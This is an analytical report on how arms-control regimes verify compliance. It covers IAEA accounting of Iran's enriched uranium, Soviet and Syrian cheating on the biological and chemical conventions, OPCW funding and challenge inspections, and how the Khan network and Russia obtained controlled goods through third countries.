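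Inspectors knew much less about Iran's centrifuges. Since February 2021 they had been unable to enter the workshops where Iran makes and assembles centrifuge parts, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). Iran could therefore have made centrifuges for a hidden plant without the agency noticing. Iran had also stopped applying the Additional Protocol, so the agency could not give credible assurance that no such plant existed.

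On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to an inspection. The inspectors planned to go the next day, but the bombing began (The Times of Israel, *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*). They still don't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains uranium.

The agency's last estimate of the stock held as uranium hexafluoride gas is for 13 June 2025. The last column below gives the most uranium-235 each part could contain.

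| Enrichment | Uranium (kg) | Uranium-235 at most (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 60 per cent | 440.9 | 264.5 |
| Up to 20 per cent | 184.1 | 36.8 |
| Up to 5 per cent | 6,024.4 | 301.2 |
| Up to 2 per cent | 2,391.1 | 47.8 |

The calculation for the most highly enriched part is

440.9 kg × 0.6 = 264.5 kg of uranium-235

264.5 ÷ 25 = about 10.6 significant quantities

Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg and estimated the other 8 kg from the plants' operating records. Those 8 kg contain at most 4.8 kg of uranium-235, about a fifth of a significant quantity. The amount Iran had in June 2025 is therefore much less uncertain than what has happened to it since.

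The 5 per cent material contains more uranium-235 but is much further from use in a bomb. Enriching uranium to 60 per cent takes well over nine tenths of the separation work needed to reach 90 per cent. Grossi said the stock could allow Iran to make up to ten bombs, but that this did not mean Iran had one, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Iran would still have to enrich the material further, turn it into metal and build the rest of the weapon.

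The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety by the end of June 2025, and in July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law. Some inspectors returned that autumn under an agreement reached in Cairo and visited the Bushehr power plant and four undamaged facilities in Tehran, according to the agency's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). They never got into the bombed plants. Iran ended the agreement in November 2025, and inspectors have been able to inspect only Bushehr since the second round of strikes began in February 2026.

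In July 2025 the agency told Iran that a check of its highly enriched uranium was already overdue, because the agency aims to check such material every month. By 13 November 2026, when Grossi sent his latest report to member states, 17 months had passed without one. He wrote that the agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", according to The Times of Israel. The agency had lost what it calls "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record of seals, camera recordings and measurements that shows material has stayed where it was.

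This doesn't mean that Iran has diverted the uranium. *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), from Tabnak, an Iranian news site that published much of the November report, makes the same point but acknowledges that the agency can't offer assurance either way. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Iran has moved some of the uranium to a secret use. If inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of detecting this and found nothing wrong, the outsider should lower the estimate to about 2 per cent. Without an inspection, the estimate stays at 20 per cent.

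There is some indirect evidence about Iran's uranium stock. Grossi said in June 2026 that there was a "widespread impression" that it had not moved. The agency and Western powers believed that most of it had survived the 2025 strikes, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. In October Grossi saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its damaged plants, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026) reported. But satellite images in early 2026 had shown regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored much of the material. The vehicles could have been moving uranium or clearing debris, and satellite images can't replace a count of the cylinders in the tunnels.

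Iran argues that it can't safely admit inspectors while the United States threatens further attacks. The IAEA accepts that the strikes created an "unprecedented situation" but insists that a state may not suspend its safeguards agreement. Iran also complained that an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear work could tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi replied that inspectors would protect confidential information. On 29 November 2026 Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency must condemn the strikes before asking to see the bombed sites, according to Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026).

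If inspectors return, they may face a problem like the one they had in South Africa, but with less cooperation and in damaged buildings. They would need to find the cylinders, weigh them and measure the enrichment of the uranium inside. If the bombing had made a tenth of the 60 per cent material impossible to recover or measure, the gap in the accounts would be about 26 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than a significant quantity. Inspectors could not tell from the accounts alone whether that uranium lay under the rubble or Iran had moved it.

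## How the chemical and biological conventions dealt with cheating

The chemical and biological conventions ban much the same conduct, but only the chemical one has inspectors. The Soviet Union cheated on the biological convention on a large scale, and Syria did the same with the chemical one. Comparing the two cases gives some idea of what inspectors add. The comparison is rough, because a culture of bacteria is easier to hide than a thousand tonnes of nerve agent, and because the Soviet Union could resist outside pressure far better than Syria.

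### A weapons programme behind a drug company

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972 and ratified it in 1975. Between those dates its leaders created Biopreparat, whose main purpose was to develop germ weapons and prepare to mass-produce them. It looked like a civilian drug company and did make vaccines and antibiotics. At its height in the 1980s, the whole Soviet programme employed perhaps 60,000 people, about half of them in Biopreparat, and worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later claimed that a single plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in a wartime production run. The evidence for the programme's research and factories is better than the evidence for finished weapons.

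When members of the Biological Weapons Convention began exchanging information annually in 1987, the Soviet Union left its weapons work out of its reports, and nobody had the right to check them.

Alibek also wrote that he had believed the United States was secretly doing the same until December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites during an exchange of visits. By his account, his superiors still wanted a report accusing the Americans, so visits might not have changed Soviet policy. But the tour gave him the kind of reassurance that supporters of inspection hope for, almost two decades late.

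### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979 people began dying of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals with a military biological laboratory called Compound 19. At least 66 died. Soviet officials blamed black-market meat from infected animals, a known source of anthrax, and the KGB seized the hospital records. The United States suspected an accident at the laboratory and asked for an explanation in 1980, but had no way to test the answer. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented the meat explanation to American scientists, some of whom, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found it plausible.

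Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had meanwhile kept tissue samples hidden from the KGB. The samples showed bleeding in the lymph nodes of the chest, a sign of inhaled spores, whereas infected meat mainly damages the gut. After the Soviet collapse, Meselson's team interviewed victims' families and mapped where each victim had been during the day on 2 April 1979. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from Compound 19, and livestock had died in villages further along the same line. This pattern matched that day's wind, which blew from the north, whereas cases caused by meat would have clustered around the places where people bought it.

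The team published its findings in 1994, 15 years after the outbreak. Inspectors free to interview families and examine tissue could have done the same work within months.

### Defectors and the 1992 admission

Outsiders learned the scale of the programme from people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. Britain and the United States then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and their experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts restricted what they saw, but the visitors noticed aerosol-testing equipment that was hard to explain as vaccine work. Alibek left for the United States in 1992.

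Boris Yeltsin, who was the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused it and banned offensive work that April. Russia told the United Nations that the programme had run until March 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect. Wasil and colleagues blame the lack of verification and too much reliance on what governments report about themselves.

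A 1992 agreement between Russia, Britain and the United States led to visits to non-military sites, but talks on opening Russia's military laboratories collapsed in the mid-1990s. Since 2021 the US State Department has assessed that Russia maintains an offensive biological weapons programme, which Russia denies.

The United States never took a complaint under the Biological Weapons Convention to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Russia became the first government to do so in 2022, when it accused the United States and Ukraine of running weapons laboratories. Its proposal for an investigation received two votes in favor and three against, with ten abstentions.

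### The protocol that failed in 2001

The Soviet revelations persuaded many governments that the convention needed inspectors, and from 1995 its members negotiated a protocol to provide them. The draft, about 210 pages long by 2001, would have required governments to declare their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain large production plants. Inspectors would have visited some declared sites chosen at random, and could have investigated a suspicious site or outbreak after a complaint.

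In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said that amending it would not help. One of his objections was that visits could expose commercial and military secrets. A drug company's most valuable assets may be a strain of microbe and the conditions in which it grows, and a visitor might learn something about both from the equipment or a swab. Russian teams had already visited Pfizer plants under the 1992 agreement. The American government also had biodefence work that it didn't want to reveal.

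The United States also doubted that inspectors would catch cheats. Suppose there are 1,000 declared sites and five of them conceal weapons work. Inspectors notice something suspicious at half of the guilty sites and, because so much ordinary equipment is ambiguous, at 5 per cent of the innocent ones:

guilty sites flagged = 5 × 0.5 = 2.5

innocent sites flagged = 995 × 0.05 = about 50

Only about one suspicion in 20 would be right. A government could also put its weapons work in an undeclared building. In a secret project called Bacchus, the Pentagon had recently built a small germ-production plant in Nevada from commercially available equipment to find out whether such a plant could be detected.

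Supporters of the protocol replied that inspectors did not need to see everything. A host could cover equipment and restrict access, as under the chemical convention, and drug companies already let national regulators into their plants. They also thought Washington was judging the protocol by the wrong standard. Inspectors could ask follow-up questions at the 50 or so innocent sites, while a cheat would have to keep false records and train staff to lie. Some also complained that the United States had itself insisted on several of the limits that weakened the draft.

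Iraq offers the best evidence on whether biological inspectors can catch a cheat. UN inspectors uncovered its nuclear programme in 1991, but colleagues looking for germ weapons at first found no proof. They then traced imports of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, and counted 39 tonnes, when Iraqi hospitals needed perhaps 200 kg a year. Iraq could not explain the difference. It admitted making germ agents in July 1995, but admitted putting them into weapons only after Hussein Kamel defected the following month. Inspectors with extraordinary powers had exposed the programme, but it took them four years. The protocol would have given its inspectors much less access, so Mahley had good reason to doubt that they would find a hidden plant quickly. His argument is weaker as a case for having no inspectors, because the Iraqi investigation began with records of purchases that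 a government would struggle to conceal completely.

In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the members' review conference broke up without agreement.

### What negotiators had agreed by late 2026

Members returned seriously to verification only at their 2022 review conference, which set up a working group on strengthening the convention. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by Richard Guthrie, describes the group's penultimate session, held in Geneva in August 2026. By the end, delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft report, counting passages they had accepted only informally. But the group works by consensus, and the agreed passages bind nobody until everyone accepts the whole report. On the first day, several delegations objected to passages they had already accepted in informal talks.

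The draft would set up another group, open to all members, to discuss what verification might be possible, but it would not create inspectors. In a United Nations transcript, a delegate proposes three broad subjects for that group: prohibited activities, agents and their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery. The United States questioned references to "legally-binding" arrangements. Guthrie names Russia and Iran as the two delegations that had objected to the general direction of the talks in recent sessions. Many of the other disputes concerned trade. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a split between states that want easier access to biological materials and technology and those that want to keep the right to refuse sales.

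The last session is due on 7–11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*, and a review conference is to consider the results in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic about December but warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding." Guthrie reports that some delegates were already wondering whether to work through the 1925 Geneva Protocol instead.

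The American position had seemed to change in September 2025, when President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust." Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged other governments to use the political opening and worry less about the details. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) was more sceptical, noting that Trump had spent less than two minutes on the subject and offered little substance. Guthrie's reports from August 2026 record no American proposal for such a system and mention AI mainly as a source of new risks. The White House also had few people to design one. UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reported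 that the White House biosecurity team had shrunk from about 30 specialists to a handful, some of them part-time or on loan.

Software could plausibly help by comparing purchases, publications and satellite images across thousands of laboratories, much as people did with Iraq's growth medium. But, as in the inspection example above, there would be many legitimate sites for each one that was violating the rules. There are also few known weapons programmes to train the software on. Someone would still have to visit the laboratories it flagged, and nobody has the right to do so.

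### Syria joins the chemical convention

On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack on Eastern Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people, according to American intelligence. The United States blamed President Bashar al-Assad's government and threatened air strikes. The government denied responsibility, but under pressure from Washington and from Syria's ally Russia, it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September. It declared 26 sites and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

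The OPCW had never overseen disarmament during a civil war. Uzumcu (2024), the organisation's head at the time, recalls that the UN wanted to lead the operation, while he argued that his inspectors should lead it, as they had in other countries. They settled on a joint mission, and more than 30 countries and the European Union paid into its fund. Syrian trucks took the chemicals to the port of Latakia, and foreign ships carried away the last of the declared stock in June 2014. An American ship, the Cape Ray, neutralised the most dangerous chemicals at sea.

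By then Syrian forces had begun dropping chlorine. Because chlorine has ordinary uses, inspectors could not remove it from the country as they had removed the ingredients of sarin. They could only establish afterwards that someone had used it as a weapon, which an OPCW fact-finding team did within months. In August 2016, a joint UN and OPCW investigation blamed the Syrian government for chlorine attacks for the first time.

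Syria had also kept the means to use sarin. In April 2017, a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. Chemists could compare the sarin with Syria's stock because inspectors had samples of an ingredient that Syria had declared in 2013. They found the same distinctive impurities in those samples and in samples from the attack, including some that the Syrian government had supplied. The joint investigators concluded that the sarin had most likely come from Syria's stock and that the government was responsible.

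Russia then used its Security Council veto to end the joint investigation. In June 2018 OPCW members responded by voting 82 to 24 to let the OPCW itself name the perpetrators of attacks. By January 2026 its investigators had attributed six attacks to Assad's forces and one, with mustard gas, to the Islamic State group, according to Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy*. Russia accuses the OPCW of fabricating evidence and relying on "mock witnesses", according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Even if the witnesses were unreliable, that would not explain the chemical match at Khan Shaykhun.

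In April 2021 members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons suspended Syria's right to vote, a penalty they had never imposed before, according to AP (2026). The suspension came about seven years after the first chlorine attacks and did Assad very little harm.

Removing the declared stock probably still saved lives. None of the later gas attacks killed nearly as many people as the one on Ghouta, and chlorine is much less deadly than sarin. American air strikes in 2017 and 2018 may also have discouraged larger attacks.

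### What inspectors found after Assad

OPCW experts had doubted Syria's declaration since 2014. They had found traces of nerve agents that the declaration did not explain, and could not confirm Syria's claim to have converted about 2,000 chemical bombs into conventional ones. But they depended on Assad's officials for access and documents. Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in.

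In January 2026 a UN official told the Security Council that Syria's chemical weapons programme might have involved more than 100 sites beyond the 26 that Assad had declared. Inspectors planned to visit all of them, but mines, fighting and Israeli air strikes made some visits dangerous.

In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets. According to Defence24, Syria's representative said there were more than 70 and also reported ingredients for sarin. The new government then declared another production plant, two weapons stores and a chemical used to make nerve agents. In July OPCW members restored Syria's voting rights. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 empty bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under their supervision since 2014. This removed a means of delivering gas but did not destroy any gas.

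Inspectors had resolved only seven of their 26 questions about Syria's original declaration. The government had handed over more than 100,000 documents, according to Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*. SANA, Syria's state news agency, reported that in early November 2026 a team found more equipment that had probably served to make or use chemical weapons.

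| | Soviet biological programme | Syrian chemical programme |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating under the convention | From 1975 | From 2013 |
| First strong evidence for outsiders | 1989, from a defector | 2014, from inspectors |
| First authoritative account of who was responsible | 1992, from Russia itself | 2016, from international investigators |
| Penalty under the convention | None | Loss of voting rights, 2021 |
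| Wider access to sites | From 1991, never to military laboratories | After the government fell in 2024 |

Inspectors clearly helped the world get an official finding sooner. But part of the difference in timing arose because gas attacks have witnesses and victims, while the Soviet Union hid its biological programme in laboratories. The two conventions seem more alike in how well they found hidden weapons. Inspectors suspected for a decade that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but they could not find the bombs until the government that had hidden them was gone.

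### Russia's use of toxic chemicals

Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2017. In March 2018 someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok nerve agent. They survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, later died after handling a discarded bottle of it. In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill from an agent of the same family. OPCW laboratories confirmed the chemicals in both cases. Russia denied involvement, as EVZ's *Occidentul se pregătește să ia măsuri împotriva Rusiei* reported. Britain thinks it "highly likely" that Russia used the toxin epibatidine to kill Navalny in prison in 2024, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

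An assassin needs only a tiny amount of nerve agent, so verifying the destruction of 40,000 tonnes could not have prevented these poisonings. Laboratories can identify the agent, but that alone does not establish who used it. Britain's case against Russia over the Salisbury poisoning also rested on ordinary police work, including camera footage of the suspects.

In Ukraine the main complaint is about riot control agents such as tear gas. Police may use them, but the convention forbids armies to use them as a method of warfare, partly because gas can drive soldiers out of their trenches and into gunfire. From November 2024 OPCW teams reported the tear gas CS in samples from front-line positions, though they had no mandate to say who had used it. The United States has also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. In November 2026 Ukraine published its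 own investigation, which blamed Russia. OPCW staff confirmed that the investigation's methods met OPCW standards, according to the British statement published by the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero. Britain asked for the OPCW itself to identify those responsible.

Russia denies the charges and accuses Ukraine of using toxic chemicals with American help, the Russian news site News.ru reported in 2023. Russia also calls the OPCW's investigators illegitimate and withholds the part of its dues that would fund them, according to Sputnik's *Russia to Withhold Part of Contribution to OPCW That Funds US-Imposed Team* (2023).

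Members have responded mainly by keeping Russia off the OPCW's Executive Council. Russia won 65 votes in 2023, one short of the minimum. Its total fell to 51 in 2025 and 46 in November 2026, when Poland and Estonia took the two available seats with 117 and 111 votes, according to TASS (2026). Russia still has a vote in the full conference, and there is no sign that losing its council seat has changed its conduct in Ukraine.

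### Why no government has asked for a challenge inspection

By the start of 2025, nearly 28 years after the chemical convention took effect, no government had used the convention's strongest tool, the challenge inspection of a suspected site. In statements to the OPCW in October and November 2026, Britain called Russia the gravest threat to the convention but did not propose a challenge inspection.

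The main reason is probably the risk that inspectors will find nothing. Suppose a government is 80 per cent sure that a site holds illegal weapons, and thinks inspectors have an even chance of finding them if they are there. The inspectors then have a 60 per cent chance of finding nothing, which would let the accused government claim to have been cleared. The accuser may also have to reveal how it knew about the site.

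The rules also give a cheating government time to hide evidence. The accused government gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach the country, and may then keep them outside the buildings for up to 108 hours, which makes five days in all. Inspectors can watch the exits for part of that time, and traces of chemicals are hard to remove completely, but five days is enough to destroy a few grams of nerve agent and clean a laboratory.

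Other methods also suit the recent cases better than demanding an inspection. Britain wanted independent confirmation of which poison was used in Salisbury, so it invited the OPCW to take samples there. Ukraine needs evidence about what fell on its trenches, which an inspection of a Russian factory would not provide. In Syria the OPCW already had special powers under the 2013 agreement. Governments also fear that the accused country would retaliate by demanding an inspection of one of their own sensitive sites.

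The threat of a challenge inspection may still deter some cheating, since no government can be sure that a rival will never request one. But the longer states go without requesting one, the more drastic the first request will look, and inspectors have only practised the procedure in exercises.

### The OPCW runs short of money

By November 2026 the OPCW was having trouble paying for the work its members did agree on. It had not received about €20 million, a quarter of its annual budget, and had used up an €8 million reserve. The United States, its largest contributor, had paid only 20 per cent of its €17 million share by October, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). The unpaid €13.6 million would account for about two thirds of the shortfall.

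The OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, asked all divisions to pause operational work from 1 December, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026). She warned that planned operations would have to stop from 1 January if the money did not arrive very soon, according to Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026). The State Department declined to discuss specific payments but said it cared about the OPCW's mission and the efficient use of its budget, according to Head Topics' *OPCW事務局長が財政危機を表明 米国拠出金未納が主因* (2026).

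The pause could halt missions to Syria, where inspectors now have the access that Assad denied them. Members had also planned to restore routine industrial inspections to 241 in 2027. Russia withholds money because it objects to particular investigations. The United States supports those investigations, but its unpaid contributions threaten far more of the organisation's work.

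## How nuclear and military goods moved through third countries

Secret weapons programmes usually need foreign equipment, and a government that can't buy it directly will often buy it through a country with weaker rules. The exporting state licenses the first sale but relies on the next country's officials to control re-export, and they may have a different control list, too few staff, or no wish to upset a good customer.

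Enforcement is uneven even among governments that have promised to apply the same rules. Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, point out that South Africa and Turkey belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group while workshops there made centrifuge equipment for Libya. Membership helped the smugglers, because firms in other member states could sell to those workshops with hardly any checks on how the goods would be used.

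Free-trade zones exist to move cargo quickly, so customs officers there tend to ignore goods that are only passing through. A front company hides the real buyer from the seller, and investigating such a company costs far more than registering one. If the company lies about how the goods will be used, the lie is hard to disprove when the goods are dual-use. A part just below a control list's threshold may need no licence but still be good enough for a weapon.

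### The Khan network

In the 1970s, Abdul Qadeer Khan bought centrifuge parts in Europe for Pakistan's enrichment plant. He later used the same contacts to sell to other countries. Iran became his first major customer in 1987. In late 1990 he offered centrifuges and a bomb design to Iraq, where officials suspected an American trap and asked for a sample first. They later told inspectors that nothing had arrived. North Korea received at least centrifuge designs, a few sample machines and lists of possible suppliers, according to Albright and Hinderstein.

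Much of the trade ran through Dubai, where Khan's associate B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman, had a computer company. Tahir got to know Khan by selling air conditioners to his laboratory. According to the Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation* (2004), Tahir told investigators that he sent two containers of used centrifuges on to Iran in 1994 or 1995, and that an Iranian paid about $3 million in cash. The roughly 500 older centrifuges that Iran received in the mid-1990s could have made about a quarter of the weapons-grade uranium needed for one bomb each year.

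Libya wanted a complete plant. Its representatives met Khan in Istanbul in 1997, and Libya eventually ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a better design, enough for roughly ten bombs a year. Each machine had about 100 different components, so the order came to around a million parts. No single workshop could make them all without attracting attention. Workshops in Turkey assembled motors and power supplies, and a South African company built the equipment to feed uranium gas into the machines and draw it out. Spanish and Italian machine tools went to Libya for a factory to make spare parts.

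The aluminium parts came from Scomi Precision Engineering, a factory with about 30 permanent staff in Shah Alam, Malaysia. Its managers said they thought they were making parts for the oil and gas industry. The factory bought 300 tonnes of aluminium from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company, in grades that needed no licence. Between December 2002 and August 2003 it sent four shipments to Dubai, for about 13 million ringgit ($3.4 million at the time). Malaysian law didn't cover the parts. When police showed photographs of them to Malaysian nuclear experts, they could not say for certain that the parts belonged to a centrifuge.

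The CIA had already penetrated the factory. According to Frontline/World, satellites followed the last shipment to Dubai, where someone relabelled it "used machinery" and moved it to the BBC China, a German-owned ship. On 4 October 2003 officials searched the ship at Taranto in Italy and removed five containers. The Malaysian police list 25,442 parts of nine kinds in them, about 2.5 per cent of what the Libyan plant needed.

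The seizure was more important for exposing the network than for stopping the parts. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December and opened its files, which led investigators to the other workshops. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reported that South African police raided one near Johannesburg in September 2004 and found a system designed to run 1,000 centrifuges. Khan had confessed on Pakistani television that February, and Pakistan's president pardoned him. Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him in person.

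Even this operation missed Turkish-made parts that were also aboard the BBC China and went on to Libya, and Tahir said he sent another consignment through Dubai two weeks after the search. Better paperwork might not have stopped Khan much earlier. Albright and Hinderstein report that Western intelligence agencies suspected Pakistani help to Iran by the early 1990s, but that Pakistani governments denied everything and Washington had other priorities. The network's designs and manuals were also easy to copy, and nobody could be sure of having recovered every set.

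Still, Libya had no working plant six years after the Istanbul meeting, and Albright and Hinderstein thought it would have needed another four or five. Libya's lack of engineers explains some of the delay. Export controls also forced the network to spread its work over several countries, and the South African company tried and failed to make the most difficult part, the steel rotor. More shipments meant more chances of discovery. If a network needs 20 shipments and each has a 10 per cent chance of being caught, the chance that all 20 get through is 12 per cent.

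### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In the early 1980s the Soviet navy got the few propeller-milling machines it needed from Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, which sold four to a Leningrad shipyard for $17.4 million. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, supplied the computer controls. Each machine was two storeys high, weighed over 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller 30 feet across by moving along nine axes at once, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case*. CoCom banned such sales, so Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler, permitted model to a civilian electricity project.

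After the machines arrived in 1983, Kongsberg employees restored their full capability at the shipyard. The next year Toshiba Machine sold four smaller milling machines for $10.7 million, described them as drilling machines, and again got its licence easily. Two trading companies handled the sales. According to The Christian Science Monitor, one knew about the deception and the other apparently did not.

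An employee of the first trading company wrote to CoCom about the sale in late 1985, but Japanese officials accepted Toshiba Machine's denial. Norway admitted the violation in early 1987 and Japan by July, after what the CIA's *The Toshiba Case* calls "several months of foot-dragging". A law firm hired by the parent company, Toshiba Corporation, then described secret meetings, the silencing of whistle-blowers and the burning of records, according to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*. Some employees defended the sale by saying they believed companies in other countries were breaking the rules too.

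A Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $16,000, and gave two managers suspended sentences. Japan barred the company from exporting to communist countries for a year, and the parent company's chairman and president resigned. In 1988 the US Congress imposed the most expensive penalty, a three-year ban on imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company and on American government contracts with both parent companies. By then Japan had tightened its enforcement considerably, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan curbs sale of illegal technology to Soviet bloc*.

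The machines probably helped a Soviet programme to make submarines quieter that was already under way, though how much is unknown. The Pentagon claimed that they had made the submarines much harder to detect. A smoothly finished propeller makes less noise, and visiting Toshiba employees reported seeing the shipyard mill a "very twisted propeller" of a kind suited to quiet submarines. But the yard had installed only two of the large machines by December 1983, and Western navies had noticed quieter Soviet submarines in the late 1970s. A spy ring led by John Walker, an American naval officer, had also warned Moscow how easily the Americans could track its submarines. Much of a submarine's noise comes from engines and pumps inside the hull, which a better propeller does not quieten.

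### Russia's purchases since 2022

The export restrictions imposed on Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022 had to stop far more trade. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Britain drew up a joint list of 50 types of goods that Russian weapons makers needed most, from processors and navigation equipment to ball bearings and computer-controlled machine tools. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade data in 2022, so researchers have to estimate how much still reached Russia.

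Studies of sanctioned trade with Russia have used different evidence. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) added up what Russia's trading partners reported selling to it. (CHP stands for "common high priority", the name of the joint list.) *Trade sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) used Russian customs records to compare restricted goods with unrestricted ones before and after the invasion. *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) counted the products for which other suppliers had made up the lost volume. *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia* (Ito, 2026) focused on what European companies had stopped selling and where it might have gone instead.

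| Study | Measure | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ito | Direct EU exports of priority goods to Russia | 2019–2024 | Down 93 per cent because of the embargo |
| Risinger and colleagues | Value of priority goods from all reporting countries | To late 2025 | Down by more than half for an extended period |
| Egorov and colleagues | All restricted goods, from every country | Through 2023 | Down 27 per cent |
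| Emlinger and Lefebvre | Priority products whose lost volume others fully replaced | 2021–2023 | 73 per cent of products |

The last figure is weak evidence that the controls failed, because it gives a cheap bearing the same weight as an advanced processor. Russia replaced Western roller bearings easily but had much more trouble with integrated circuits, the list's top priority. In 2021 it bought about $20 million worth of circuits a month from the Netherlands, and sales from Hong Kong, its largest supplier since then, have not replaced even that trade. Counting methods don't explain the whole disagreement. Emlinger and Lefebvre think Russia was spending more on these goods by 2023, whereas Risinger and colleagues find a large fall but acknowledge that their records undercount evasion. The United Arab Emirates, for example, supplied about 5 per cent of the priority goods in 2023 but publishes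 no product-level figures.

Much of what Russia now buys comes directly from the country that made it. China's share of Russia's priority imports rose from 25–30 per cent before the war to 75–85 per cent, and many of those goods are Chinese-made substitutes. Ito found only limited evidence that European goods reached Russia through countries friendly to it, and more evidence that those countries sold Russia their own goods. There are still some signs of re-export. European sales of some restricted goods to Kazakhstan rose after 2021, as did Kazakhstan's sales to Russia. Hong Kong resells many foreign chips. Ukrainian investigators regularly find Western components in Russian weapons, so some do get through, but these finds don't establish how many.

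### What Russia paid

Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, estimate that by 2025 Russia was paying China about 300 per cent more for priority goods than China's other customers paid. Yet across all its suppliers, Russia paid less than 50 per cent above the world price for most of the war. Both can be true because Chinese goods are often cheaper than other makes. If a Chinese part costs Russia $4 and other buyers $1, and the average world price for that type of part is $3, Russia pays 300 per cent more than China's other customers but only 33 per cent more than the world price.

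These price estimates are less reliable than the estimates of trade. Customs records give an average price for a broad category, so a buyer who chooses better machines appears to pay a mark-up. Russia was already paying China more than other buyers did in 2021. The overall mark-up seems to have fallen in recent months, and the researchers have not yet explained why.

Emlinger and Lefebvre compared prices for the same product from the same country before and after the invasion and found that priority goods had become 122 per cent more expensive. They attribute most of the general rise in Russia's import prices to sellers taking larger profits now that their Western competitors have gone. Some of Russia's war spending therefore goes to Chinese and other middlemen. Russia may also be getting worse goods, because its new suppliers charged less than Western ones before the war.

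Egorov and colleagues found that Russian companies that had relied on imports that were later restricted lost 14 per cent of their output through 2023, and that competitors did not make up the difference. Companies in the military supply chain suffered similar losses. Weapons production may have fallen by less, because the government could move scarce parts to the factories it cared about most.

### When banks became the target

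In December 2023 President Biden signed an order that let the United States punish foreign banks for handling payments for Russia's military industry. A bank in Mumbai or Almaty may earn very little from such payments and would lose far more if it could no longer deal in dollars. It also sees every customer's transactions, so it has more information than a customs officer inspecting one container.

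India shows how quickly this could work. Each month in 2023, it sold Russia $1 million to $10 million worth of certain electronic components, navigation equipment and cameras. Sales reached $69 million in June 2024. In July, the US deputy Treasury secretary, Wally Adeyemo, reportedly warned the Indian Banks' Association in a letter. Sales rose to $137 million in August, then fell to $7 million in September. Malaysia's sales of bearings and similar parts also fell, from $20 million in August 2024 to less than $1 million in most months of 2025.

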